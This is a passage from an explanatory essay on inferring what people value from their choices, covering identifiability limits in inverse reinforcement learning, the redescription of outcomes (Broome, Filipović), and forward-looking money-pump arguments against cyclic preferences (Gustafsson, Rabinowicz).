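Looking inside the agent is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. If she calls, she may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her goals are opposite in the two cases, but her action is the same. If Alice were a computer program, reading its code could show which goal she has. One program would estimate her chances from the cards and call when they are good, and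 the other would estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call when they are bad. This works only if we know what the program's variables stand for, and the same problem arises when we interpret brain activity.

People routinely judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. An observer could borrow these assumptions, but they vary between people. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

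### What a choice model lets an observer recover

Most researchers avoid the general problem by fixing a choice model in advance, as is usual in *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from an agent's actions over a series of steps. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out what an observer with unlimited data could learn about the reward function under each of the three most common models. A *policy* is a complete plan for what to do in each situation.

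| Choice model | What the observer learns if the model is right | Errors in the model that leave this intact |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent always chooses optimally** | Which policies are best | None |
| **Boltzmann: better actions are more likely** | How all policies rank | A wrong noise level |
| **Maximum causal entropy: the agent trades reward against keeping its behaviour varied** | How all policies rank | A wrong weight on variety |

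Noisy choices can reveal more about preferences than error-free ones. Someone who always takes tea from a menu of tea, coffee and water never shows which of the other two she prefers. If she takes tea 80 per cent of the time, coffee 15 per cent and water 5 per cent, an observer can rank all three with the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose better options more often. The model also tolerates more errors if the observer only needs to find the best policy, as long as the agent takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes.

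But these results apply only to the environment where the observer watched the agent. Suppose a woman values pasta at 4 but orders the chef's surprise, which is fish half the time and lamb half the time. She may value fish at 10 and lamb at 0, or the reverse. The surprise is worth 5 on average in both cases, so her order doesn't tell us which she prefers. If the kitchen starts serving fish 90 per cent of the time, the surprise is worth 9 if she prefers fish and 1 if she prefers lamb, so we no longer know whether to order it for her.

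With stronger tastes, a tiny change in the odds can have the same effect. If fish is worth 100 and lamb −90, or the reverse, the surprise is still worth 5 on average at even odds. When the chance of fish rises to 51 per cent, the surprise is worth 6.9 in the first case, which is more than the pasta, and 3.1 in the second, which is less.

Mistakes about how the agent discounts the future cause similar problems. Suppose a traveller values a reward tomorrow at 0.9 of the same reward today. A hotel that gives her 9 on arrival and costs her 10 on leaving the next day is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as a hotel she doesn't care about. An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.8 would calculate that the first hotel is worth 1 to her. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor or the odds, however small, can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. On their scale,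 two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. The inferred function can be at distance 0.5 from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated.

These are worst cases, and real errors may be much milder. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong choice model could cause large errors, but the errors shrank as the model improved. Tiny changes in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors, but this result relies on agents who are almost indifferent to everything, and Skalse and Abate accept that such agents may be rare.

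More realistic models introduce their own ambiguities. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers someone who divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

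What she does depends on how she handles this conflict. A resolute person joins and exercises, a naive one joins and goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees the problem and never joins. So the same values can produce three different patterns of behaviour. Even an observer who knows which type she is and has unlimited data generally cannot tell from her behaviour which policy would be best if she discounted the future at a constant rate and so had no such reversals.

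### Which differences count

The observer also has to decide when two options are the same. A person may treat coffee at breakfast and coffee at bedtime as different options, and a polite guest may treat the last apple in a bowl as different from any other apple.

The philosopher John Broome gives an example of a full cycle. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. The cycle disappears if "home without being a coward" and "home as a coward" count as different options.

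*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) applies this method to Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Splitting Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" makes his preferences transitive too. The same method removes any cycle. If a record describes every option by the menu and date on which it appeared, no option appears twice, so the number of violations is always zero.

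Broome solves this by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference, so Maurice is consistent. Herb wants only a high return, so the name of the rejected share doesn't count as a difference. On this view, an observer can't count violations without first judging which preferences are reasonable.

Filipović objects that this judgement can be circular. Suppose Maurice avoids staying at home only because he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. To know whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse, we first have to know whether he can rationally treat it as a different outcome, which is what we were trying to decide. Filipović suggests leaving the options as they are and accepting that rationality does not require transitivity in every domain.

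*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies to Broome that decision theory starts from a description containing everything that matters to the agent, and does not address whether that description is legitimate. This may satisfy an agent who already knows what matters to them, but it is less help to an observer, who is trying to find that out.

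### The money-pump argument

If cyclic preferences are irrational, an observer has some reason to treat a cycle as a mistake rather than as evidence of what someone values. In the standard argument that they are irrational, a stamp collector with cyclic preferences pays for three swaps and ends up with her original stamp, but she loses money only because she never looks ahead. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends a version in which people who look ahead also lose money.

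His example is a woman who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes in her coffee. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. She starts with one lump. In the standard money pump, a dealer swaps her cup for one with three lumps, then for one with two, and then charges her to get one lump back. If she knows the plan, she accepts the first swap and refuses the second, so she ends up with three lumps and loses nothing. Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, likewise finds that the standard pump can't exploit someone who reasons this way, and argues that some cyclic preferences are reasonable.

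Gustafsson's dealer instead announces three offers in advance. Accepting any of them ends the dealing:

1. Pay a penny to keep the cup with one lump.
2. If she refuses, swap it for a cup with two lumps.
3. If she refuses again, swap it for a cup with three lumps.

She reasons backwards from the last offer. She would accept it, because she prefers three lumps to one. The second offer is therefore a choice between two lumps and three, so she would take two. That makes the first offer a choice between two lumps and one lump minus a penny. If she prefers one lump to two by more than a penny's worth, she pays the penny. She has paid for a cup she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

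Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes an earlier money pump against people with foresight, which relied on a dealer who repeats rejected offers. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that its reasoning implausibly assumes that people would keep trusting their own rationality after acting irrationally. The three-offer version avoids this assumption because each choice it predicts ends the dealing, so people need to trust their own rationality only as long as they have made no mistake.

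She could still escape by resolving to refuse every offer. Gustafsson's argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get, and not on earlier offers. At the last offer, the woman can have one lump or three, and she prefers three. To refuse, she would have to follow her earlier plan and take the cup she likes less. Gustafsson thinks such resolute choice is not a rational way out, but someone who thinks plans can bind a rational person will reject his assumption. He also thinks that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck, so it doesn't matter that she is unlikely to meet such a dealer. Unlike the money pump index, his argument is therefore not about how much money people actually lose.

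Another objection is that preferences between pairs do not determine what to choose from a larger menu. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, suggests scoring each option by its average advantage over the others. Suppose a beats b by 3 points, b beats c by 1, and c beats a by 1. The advantages sum to 2 for a, 0 for c and −2 for b, so the agent chooses a from the full menu, despite preferring c in a choice between a and c alone. This shows that an agent with cyclic preferences can choose sensibly from three options. It doesn't stop the pump, because each step offers the agent only two options.

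*Rational choice* proposes a weaker standard, under which a series of choices should lead only to outcomes the agent would have chosen directly from all the possible outcomes. This rules out paying the penny if she would never pick one lump minus a penny when she could have one lump for free. But it doesn't require an agent who takes something from a long menu to also take it from a shorter one.

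Redescription is a problem here too. The woman might say that she prefers two lumps to "one lump, having paid for what I could have had free", and refuse the first offer for that reason. Gustafsson replies that if any difference could count, no series of choices would ever be irrational. Like Broome, he treats outcomes as the same unless it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and he argues that having missed a free cup cannot justify such a preference. He handles Maurice in the same way. Maurice may care about cowardice, not the list of alternatives, so a dealer could exploit him only if his preferences still formed a cycle after the descriptions included cowardice.

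An observer therefore can't use the money-pump argument to find out which differences matter, because the argument already relies on an answer. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that the woman's three preferences can't all be rational together. She could drop her wish for less sugar when she can't taste the difference, or decide that the sweeter taste isn't worth the extra sugar. Either change would stop the dealer, and the argument gives no reason to think one is closer than the other to what she really values.
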